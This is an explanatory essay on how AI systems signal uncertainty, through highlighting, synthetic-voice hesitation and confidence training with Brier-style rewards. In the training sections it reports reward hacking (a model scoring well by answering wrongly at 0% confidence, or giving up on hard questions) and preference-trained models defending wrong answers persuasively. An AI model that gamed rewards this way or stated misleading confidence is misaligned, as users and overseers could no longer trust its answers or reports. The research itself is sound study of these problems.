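Highlighting can show which part of an answer is doubtful, as a pause before a date does in speech. The best evidence that people respond to highlighting comes from *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023), in which 120 people were asked to compare three pairs of cars using a search tool built on GPT-3. The better car was the one with more cargo space for its length.

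For one group, the tool highlighted a measurement in red if its token probability was 50% or lower and in green if it was higher. A second group saw only the red highlights, and a third saw none. All three groups did well on the first two comparisons, where the tool was usually right. On the third comparison, the tool often gave the wrong cargo space. Only 26% of people without highlighting chose the right car, compared with 53% of those who saw only red and 58% of those who saw both colours.

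People with highlighting had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more cautious. Among those with highlighting who asked for the whole comparison in their first query, 5 of 24 asked a useful follow-up question on the second comparison, where the tool was usually right, and 15 of 31 did so on the third. Without highlighting, 2 of 19 did so on either comparison.

But the researchers had made the warning unusually good. They gave the tool the correct measurements for every query except the first in the third comparison. Its errors therefore tended to come with low probabilities, and anyone who asked again got the right figure. The experiment shows that people will act on a good warning, but it doesn't show that token probabilities normally provide one.

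In Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment, shading uncertain words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%, the opposite of the intended effect. The increase was similar for right answers (83% to 89%) and wrong ones (52% to 57%). Perhaps people found the lightly shaded words reassuring. The medical answers were also long, with many shaded words, whereas Spatharioti and colleagues highlighted only the numbers people needed for their decision.

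Highlighting low-probability tokens can also draw attention to the wrong word. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023), Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues had 30 programmers correct code written by an AI model. In one example, the code contained a 1 that should have been −1, but the highlight fell on a function name. The name was fine, but its probability was low because the model could have chosen many others.

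Highlighting the least probable tokens gave the programmers no benefit over plain code. They worked faster and made more targeted edits when the highlights marked the tokens programmers were most likely to change. To find those tokens, the researchers had asked other programmers to correct the same code. A real product would have to predict edits to code that nobody has corrected yet, which is much harder. The programmers also preferred shading to exact probabilities, which they found distracting.

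Limited access to token probabilities is a further obstacle. Spatharioti and colleagues had to use the older GPT-3 because GPT-3.5 didn't provide them.

*HoT* (2025) presents a method in which a model supports its answer by highlighting the facts it used from the question, but warns that these highlights may lead people to accept wrong answers. As a possible remedy, the researchers had a second model rate each highlight. It gave low confidence to 14% of highlights in wrong answers and 6% in right ones. But it gave high confidence to 73% of the highlights in wrong answers, so most of them would still have looked reliable.

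### Several answers, or both sides of one

A chatbot could also show several answers and let users see whether the answers agree. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025) reports that this made no significant difference to how people rated the system. Some users compared the answers to check them, but some took disagreement as a sign that the model knew a lot.

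That reaction is reasonable when someone asks for holiday ideas but dangerous when they ask for the date of an event, because at most one answer can be right. The study measured people's opinions of the system, so it can't show whether they became better at finding errors.

In a small study, people thought aloud while using ChatGPT, and some said they became less confident when it changed its answer. But *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that letting participants ask follow-up questions didn't make them more accurate. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight, so follow-up questions may reassure people more often than they expose a mistake.

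A system can also present the case against an answer along with the case for it. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) compared these two-sided explanations with reasoning traces, summaries of traces and ordinary explanations. The two-sided explanations produced the least false trust and still let people detect errors accurately, while the other three could make wrong answers harder to detect. Two-sided explanations helped most when people doubted they could solve the problem themselves. Traces and summaries seemed more useful to people who were familiar with the problem, presumably because these people could follow the steps and spot a bad one.

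Two-sided explanations don't need a confidence estimate. But a chatbot can write an argument against any answer, including a correct one, so the reader still has to judge which argument is stronger.

### Making a synthetic voice sound unsure

Voice designers can give a synthetic voice the cues people produce when they hesitate. *On the role of disfluent speech for uncertainty in articulatory speech synthesis* (Bellinghausen, Fangmeier and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which 36 German students heard recordings of a robot naming fruit and vegetables. The students learned that the robot recognised each picture with a certain confidence score. In some recordings it paused for four seconds instead of one, said "äh" (the German "uh"), or raised its pitch at the end.

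An "äh", a long pause and a rising pitch each made the robot sound less certain, and all three together made it sound less certain than any one alone. But adding a long pause to an "äh" made no reliable difference, nor did adding a rising pitch to an "äh" and a pause. An earlier study with 261 students also found that the effects of these cues generally add up.

In 2022, Kirkland, Lameris and colleagues tested whole sentences with a more natural voice in *Where's the uh, hesitation?*. They trained the voice on 25 unscripted monologues by an Irish speaker, so that it could vary pitch and speed within his normal range. It read eight sentences beginning with "I think", each in three versions: without "uh", with "uh" at the start, and with "uh" in the middle, as in "I think that's the more uh, accurate version". The voice read each version at three pitches and three speeds, and 34 listeners rated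 the resulting 216 recordings from very hesitant to very confident.

The "uh" had the largest effect on how confident the voice sounded, especially in the middle of a sentence. Lower pitch and faster speech sounded more confident. The effects broadly added up, so the recordings that sounded most confident were fast and low with no "uh", and those that sounded least confident were slow and high with an "uh" in the middle. Pitch mattered less when there was an "uh", perhaps because listeners paid less attention to small differences after such an obvious cue.

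Kirkland and colleagues suggest that designers use filled pauses for large changes in apparent confidence and pitch and speed for finer ones. Average pitch may be less useful than this implies, because Goupil and colleagues found that changing it in natural recordings made no difference to how confident the speaker sounded. Kirkland's system didn't control pitch at the end of a sentence, so some of the higher-pitched recordings may have sounded doubtful because they also ended on a rise.

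Listeners rated each sentence as a whole, so the experiment doesn't show whether an "uh" before "accurate" makes people doubt that word in particular. A designer would need to know this to signal doubt about one part of a long answer.

### Whether hesitation makes a machine seem incompetent

*Talking to...uh...um...Machines* (Jacka, Peña and colleagues, 2025) found no sign that hesitation made a speech agent seem bad at its job, as a company might fear it would. Participants played a game with the agent in which they took turns describing pictures for each other to find. The agent began its descriptions with "uh" or "um" for some participants and spoke fluently for the others. Participants rated it before and after the game.

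Both agents started with similar ratings for competence and dependability. After the game, the fluent agent's ratings had fallen significantly, while the hesitant agent's had hardly changed. Ratings for human-likeness and flexibility showed no such difference. The researchers reported 61 participants but analyzed ratings from 56, with 30 in the fluent group and 26 in the hesitant one.

This is consistent with the earlier experiments, because a speaker can sound unsure of one statement without seeming generally incompetent, as people who admit doubt often do. The fall in the fluent agent's ratings is less clear. Perhaps its smooth voice led people to expect more than it could do in such a limited game.

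The hesitations also carried no information about the agent's accuracy. The researchers had recorded them in advance, and participants never learned whether they had picked the right picture. If the same result held in a commercial product, a company could protect its assistant's reputation by adding a few "ums", even when the assistant had no reason for doubt.

### What speech models do with hesitation

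Recent speech models may hesitate far less naturally than people. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 397 people to listen to short conversations and judge whether one speaker was human. In English, listeners recognised human speakers as human 87% of the time. The nine AI systems, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, passed as human only 7% to 31% of the time across the English and Chinese tests.

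The systems followed the conversation nearly as well as people did, but their rhythm was too regular. They rarely used fillers, hedges such as "probably", or pauses that suited the context. The researchers had evened out the gaps between turns, so slow replies can't explain why listeners recognised the machines.

Telling a model to hesitate doesn't fully solve this. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *SpeechParaling-Bench*, tested five speech models on reading sentences with particular features, such as a pause or stress, and on changing features such as pitch or speed partway through. Even the leading models struggled, particularly with changes within a sentence. A synthetic voice would need to make this kind of change to sound sure of most of a sentence but doubtful about the date. An AI judge compared the recordings in pairs, so the scores mainly rank the models and don't show how often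 a person would notice a failure.

Neither study tested whether the models hesitated more before wrong answers than before right ones. A model could pass as human and still say "um" at points unrelated to its accuracy.

### Hesitation for effect and hesitation from an estimate

Developers can add hesitation to a synthetic voice to make it sound natural or to convey a measured estimate of confidence, and the two can sound identical. If a voice says "uh" before a random fifth of its answers, the "uh" carries no information about the answer. Listeners who interpret it as they would a person's "uh" will doubt good answers and trust bad ones too much.

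A model that learns to speak from recordings may learn to say "uh" before rare words, because people tend to hesitate before unfamiliar or hard-to-name things. These hesitations could sometimes coincide with the model's own errors, but they would be imitations of the difficulties of the people it learned from. A developer could test whether they signal errors by counting how often the model hesitates before right and wrong answers to questions of similar difficulty.

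The program has to obtain a confidence estimate, decide when it is low enough to mention, and place the cue beside the words it applies to.

### From an estimate to a pause

Suppose a chatbot has drafted the sentence "The Suez Canal opened in 1859." Before presenting it, the program queries the model for the date ten more times. Five answers are 1859, three are 1869 and two are 1867, so the confidence estimate for 1859 is 0.5. This is below the developer's threshold of 0.6, so the program flags the date. On a screen, it shades "1859" and adds a note that other attempts gave different years. In a synthetic voice, it outputs "The Suez Canal opened in, uh, 1859."

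In this case the warning is correct. To see how often it would mislead, suppose the chatbot answers 100 such questions and gets 85 right. The table compares two thresholds using invented numbers.

| Threshold | Right answers flagged | Wrong answers flagged | Chance that a flagged answer is wrong | Chance that an unflagged answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 10 of 85 | 9 of 15 | 47% | 7% |
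| 0.8 | 25 of 85 | 12 of 15 | 32% | 5% |

Even at the lower threshold, ten of the 19 flagged answers are right, so it makes more sense for a user to check flagged answers than to reject them all. If each check takes a minute, raising the threshold to 0.8 adds 18 minutes of checking and lets the user catch three more errors, which may be worthwhile for drug doses but not for trivia questions.

The program misses six errors at the lower threshold. Some of these will be false dates that the model repeats every time, so checking for agreement can't detect them. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for scoring separate parts of an answer, warns that users may assume someone has checked the unhighlighted text. It recommends telling them that low uncertainty doesn't guarantee correctness. Green highlighting, as in Spatharioti and colleagues' experiment, could make that assumption more likely.

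The way a program combines probabilities can also hide the doubt. Suppose the developer uses token probabilities instead, and the model splits the date into "18", with a probability of 0.99, and "59", with 0.40. Villavicencio and colleagues combined the parts of a word by averaging their log probabilities. Here that gives about 0.63, so the program wouldn't flag the date, although it would if it used the lower of the two probabilities.

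Confidence is harder to show in speech. A screen can shade a date after displaying it, but a spoken system needs the confidence estimate before it reaches the date, so generating the ten extra answers would delay the reply. A listener also can't inspect an "uh" to find out what the other answers were, and may mistake it for a habit of the voice or a delay in finding a word.

Adding other hesitations for naturalness would weaken the warning. If the voice also said "uh" before a random fifth of the 81 unflagged answers, it would add about 16 "uhs", only about one of them before a wrong answer. The chance that an answer with an "uh" was wrong would fall from 47% to about 29%. A developer could instead use breaths or slight changes of speed to make the voice sound natural, and keep "uh" for doubtful answers.

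## What happens to a confidence signal when a model is trained on it?

A quiz player's pause is informative partly because she can't fully control how long she takes to remember. Training, by contrast, can directly change a model's answers, token probabilities and statements of confidence, because it changes the weights that produce them. A developer who rewards one of these signals can therefore make it either more informative or less.

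Much of this training uses reinforcement learning. The model writes many answers, a program or a person scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one earns nothing, the model's stated confidence doesn't affect its score. *SanSi* (2026) explains that such a reward trains the answer and not the probability, because the expected score is highest when the model puts all its probability on one option.

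### A penalty that favours honest confidence

A developer can change this by subtracting a penalty equal to the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. This penalty, the Brier score, comes from a 1950 paper on weather forecasts. The table shows the penalty for a model that is right 60% of the time on a given type of question.

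| Stated confidence | Penalty if right | Penalty if wrong | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |

If the true chance of being right is p and the stated confidence is c, the average penalty is p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c², which simplifies to p(1 − p) + (c − p)². The stated confidence affects only the second part, which is zero when c equals p and positive otherwise. If the penalty were the unsquared difference between confidence and outcome, the model in the table would average 0.48 by stating 60% and 0.40 by stating 100%, so exaggerating would lower its penalty.

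When the squared penalty is used alone, a model can avoid it by giving wrong answers with 0% confidence. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a small model this way, and its accuracy fell to almost zero on every set of questions. When they rewarded only correctness, the same model got 95% of the easy problems in one mathematics set right.

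Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, closed the loophole by keeping the point for a right answer and subtracting the squared penalty. If a model reports its true chance p of being right, its expected score is p − p(1 − p) = p². The expected score always rises with the chance of being right, from 0 for giving up to 0.36 for a 60% chance.

Changing the balance between the two parts of the reward can reduce accuracy. Doubling the penalty makes the expected score negative whenever the chance of being right is below 50%, so a model scores better by giving up on hard questions. When Tan and colleagues tried this on reading questions with some of the source material removed, accuracy fell from 63% to 53% on easy questions and from 21% to 10% on hard ones. The doubled penalty barely reduced accuracy on one set of mathematics problems but wiped it out on another, so a model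 trained on a reward with a loophole won't necessarily learn to exploit it.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same reward by averaging over hypothetical users who each want an answer only if the model's confidence is above some threshold, with thresholds ranging from 0 to 100%. Weighting some thresholds more heavily gives a different formula, but stating the true probability is still optimal as long as every threshold has some weight.

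This training depends on accurate grading, because the model learns to state the chance that the grader will accept its answer. If a grader rejects a tenth of right answers because of their wording, a model that is right 60% of the time scores best by stating 54%. If the grader accepts wrong answers that are well written, the model learns to be overconfident. The method also needs answers that are clearly right or wrong, so it suits a question about when the Suez Canal opened better than a request for advice about changing jobs.

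### How far the gains transfer

Damani and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. For some questions, they removed one or both paragraphs. They then tested the model on six other sets of questions, covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

| Training | Accuracy, trained task | AUROC, trained task | Calibration error, trained task | AUROC, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
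|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 40% | 0.54 | 53 points | 0.54 | 40 points |
| Rewarded for correctness | 63% | 0.50 | 37 points | 0.50 | 46 points |
| Rewarded for correctness and calibration | 62% | 0.69 | 3 points | 0.68 | 21 points |

The calibration reward barely reduced accuracy. The model's better ranking of its answers transferred almost fully to new tasks, but its calibration transferred only partly. An average error of 21 points is too large for a percentage that users are supposed to take literally, and the model still sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other. Asking the model trained only for correctness to analyse its uncertainty before stating a number reduced its error on the trained task only from 37 to 34 points, so the reward improved calibration much more than the prompt did.

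Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, think that part of the remaining error comes from the confidence levels models tend to state before reinforcement learning. At that stage, the three reasoning models they examined stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses, even though many answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model produces, so a model that almost never states 30% confidence has little chance to learn that 30% would have scored better.

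Wang and colleagues therefore added supervised training, in which the model imitates examples, before the reinforcement learning. They sampled 50 responses to each question and gave each response a confidence target halfway between the question's success rate and the response's result (100% if right, 0% if wrong). If 30 of the 50 responses are right, the right ones get a target of 80% and the wrong ones 30%, so the average target still equals the success rate of 60%. They used equal numbers of examples for each target value. The model learned confidence from all the examples but reasoning only from the right ones, so that it wouldn't learn to imitate mistakes.

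The researchers trained models on mathematics and tested them on eight sets of mathematics problems and eight sets of other questions, mostly general knowledge and reading. The extra stage improved all five reinforcement learning methods. With the reward that Damani and colleagues used, it cut calibration error from 14 to 9 points on mathematics and from 31 to 18 on the other questions. The AUROC on the other questions rose only from 0.69 to 0.71. Most of the improvement on these unfamiliar questions therefore came from more realistic levels of confidence, since the model became only slightly better at picking out its errors.

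The pattern is even clearer with the supervised stage alone, which reduced calibration error on the unfamiliar questions from 47 to 25 points but lowered the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.61.

Transfer also depends on what the model learns to state. In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026), training on trivia with a squared-error reward cut calibration error on trivia from 42 to 16 points but left the error on school mathematics almost unchanged, at 33 points. Training with targets based on the entropy of the model's own answers gave errors of 7 points on trivia and 3 on mathematics. In *CalibraRL* (2026), which also penalises misplaced confidence, results varied with the pair of training and test sets. A developer would therefore have to check calibration on each new kind of question.

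### Teaching a small model how often it is right

In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) tried to train a model without reinforcement learning. The aim was to teach Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, to state with a single answer how consistent its answers would be across ten attempts. Before training, the model gave near-maximum confidence to 98% of its answers, and its AUROC was 0.55. Cacioli preregistered the method and success criteria, which makes it harder to present a lucky result as a planned one.

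Cacioli had a model answer 2,000 trivia questions ten times each, then trained it to state a confidence level based on how many of the ten answers were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. The paper calls this count self-consistency, but computing it requires the answer key, whereas ordinary self-consistency measures only how often the answers agree. Using the key is probably why the count separated right from wrong answers almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999. A user who asks a question ten times and checks only whether the answers agree shouldn't expect such a clear separation.

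The registered experiment failed. Cacioli had kept only the questions whose most common answer was right, to avoid training on wrong answers. Almost all the remaining confidence targets were 95%, so the model learned to state 95% whatever the question. Its AUROC fell to 0.51 and its accuracy fell from 57% to 50%, and under the registered rules the project had to stop.

Cacioli then put the excluded questions back, which was not part of the plan. The AUROC rose to 0.77 on new trivia questions. A control model trained on the same targets in shuffled order scored 0.50, so learning the format of a confidence statement can't explain the gain. But the model trained on the unshuffled targets marked nearly all its answers either 95% or 5%. Those it marked 95% were right 77% of the time, and those it marked 5% were right 22% of the time. Accuracy again fell to 50%. It had fallen just as far when the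 training data contained no wrong answers, so imitating mistakes is unlikely to be the main cause of the drop.

On multiple-choice questions from other subjects, the AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.62, a modest transfer. Accuracy apparently rose from 54% to 77%, but the trained model also wrote its answers in a different format, and Cacioli had to use a different program to read them. The fix was tested on one small model in one training run, so it needs repeating. The explanation for the original failure is more convincing: a model can't learn when to express doubt from examples that contain none.

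### When training rewards assurance

Most post-training, which turns a text predictor into a chatbot, has aims other than calibration. In preference training, people or other models compare pairs of answers, and the chatbot learns to produce the kind they prefer. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters prefer fluent, assured answers and mark down those that admit uncertainty. It does not measure this preference, but *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects some evidence for it. Leng and colleagues found that reward models, which stand in for human raters during training, favour overconfidence. Wen and colleagues found that models trained on human feedback defended wrong answers more convincingly, which increased people's approval but barely changed how often the answers were right.

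Not all raters push in this direction. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined a set of comparisons judged by GPT-4V and found that, among pairs of similar length, the preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones. However, hedges that raters like as a style may not appear where the answer is uncertain.

Accuracy tests add to the pressure on models to guess when they are unsure. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that most give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right raises a model's expected score.

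OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 found that the model's probabilities matched its accuracy less well after post-training. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) later compared three versions of the open model Mistral 7B. The original and a version trained to imitate good answers were fairly well calibrated, but a version that had also had preference training was significantly worse. This is partly because the first two kinds of training penalise a model according to the probability it gave to the actual text. Honest probabilities minimise that penalty, as they do the squared penalty, but preference training does not have this property.

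The chat format may also affect chatbots' confidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that earlier studies tested chatbots only in that format, so they couldn't separate its effect from that of training. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, chatbots are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when it comes from the user.

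The damage seems to be reversible, at least on familiar tasks. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) started with a small Qwen3 model that had already been through reinforcement learning. Supervised training on seven tasks lowered its calibration error to 3 points and raised its AUROC from 0.81 to 0.88. More reinforcement learning on the same data instead made the model more accurate but left its AUROC at 0.81.

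### How reinforcement learning narrows a model's answers

Training for correctness can also weaken a confidence signal that isn't itself rewarded. Agreement between repeated answers is a useful confidence signal only if the answers vary when the model is unsure, and reinforcement learning tends to make them more alike. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) found that, during training, entropy fell steadily while sampled answers grew more similar in meaning and style.

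A loss of variety would be harmless if a model had only settled on one way of phrasing things. Saha, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested in *BODHI* whether the loss goes beyond phrasing. They collected about 20,000 solutions to 235 competition mathematics problems and had a language model group steps that meant the same thing. They then compared models trained to imitate a stronger model's solutions with versions of the same models that had also gone through reinforcement learning.

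The researchers sampled 128 continuations from each of 200 points partway through a solution. Reinforcement learning reduced the average number of distinct continuations by about two in one model and eight in the other. The most common continuation's share of the samples rose by 3 and 7 percentage points. The models had therefore lost variety in how they solved problems as well as in how they wrote the solutions down.

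The drawback was clearer in mazes. Without help, a model solved 8% of mazes before reinforcement learning and 13% after. When the researchers blocked moves into walls, it solved 63% before training and 39% after. The trained model had learned to avoid walls, but it tried fewer of the valid routes.

Reinforcement learning also made the models better at backing out of dead ends and at recovering when the researchers inserted an irrelevant step into a solution. Saha and colleagues studied only mazes and mathematics, and they didn't test whether agreement became a worse guide to correctness. It is reasonable to infer that it could, and this fits Althoubi's finding that reasoning makes a model's wrong answers match more often.

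Other kinds of training can also make a model's answers less varied. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) found that different model families lose variety at different stages, and that the wording can stay varied while the meaning converges. A user might then mistake ten differently worded answers for ten independent attempts.

As training makes a model more confident, its confidence may also depend less on the evidence. *Uncovering Shortcut Amplification in Video RLVR* (2026) studied models that answer questions about videos. Reinforcement learning made their predictions sharper, but as training went on, less of the sharpening depended on the video. The models seem to have become more confident partly by relying on patterns learned from text.

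### When certainty itself is the reward

Rewarding a model for certainty, such as low entropy, is attractive because it requires no answer key. It can also raise accuracy if the answer the model already favours is usually right.

Suppose a model gives 1859 a probability of 0.55 and 1869 a probability of 0.45. The easiest way for it to become more certain is to move the rest of the probability to 1859. The entropy then falls from 0.99 bits towards zero, but the answer is still wrong. Before training, a reader could have seen from the entropy that the model was unsure. After training, the entropy would look the same as on a question the model had always answered correctly.

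*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) tested several rewards of this kind. Training eventually collapsed, even after adjusting settings such as temperature or penalising the model for moving too far from its starting point. This is the clearest case of a signal losing its value because a developer rewarded it. The squared penalty also acts on confidence, but it compares confidence with whether the answer is correct, so raising confidence without improving the answer lowers the score.

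### Measuring a signal or training it

The case for training is strongest when users need a number they can read. Damani and colleagues also measured the average probability of the answer's tokens in the model they had rewarded only for correctness. On the trained task, this untrained signal ranked answers slightly better than the trained confidence statements (AUROC 0.72 compared with 0.69). But its calibration error was 36 points, compared with 3 for the trained statements, and its AUROC was lower on new tasks (0.60 compared with 0.68). Users can also read stated confidence without having access to token probabilities.

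In Cacioli's experiment, a simple classifier that read Gemma's activations before any confidence training had an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.77 for the rescued model's stated confidence and 0.70 for the entropy of the first token. Reading the activations also did not change the model's answers, whereas training it to state its confidence lowered its accuracy by seven points.

A classifier like this also needs training, on examples of right and wrong answers, but the model gets no reward based on the classifier's output. In that respect, the classifier is the closest equivalent to a listener who has learned to read a speaker's pauses without the speaker's knowledge. The developer can also use it to check the trained statements, and investigate if the model starts stating high confidence where its activations indicate doubt.

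Classifiers can be poor at unfamiliar tasks, though. Damani and colleagues trained a second full-sized model to judge the first one's answers. On mathematics, its AUROC was higher than that of the first model's trained confidence statements (0.78 compared with 0.67), but on other subjects it was lower (0.55 compared with 0.60).

Training and model selection can affect a confidence signal even if developers only measure it and never use it as a reward. Ordinary post-training changes the probabilities and activations the signal relies on, even if nobody intends this. A developer who makes ten versions of a chatbot and releases the one that looks most confident has selected for confidence.
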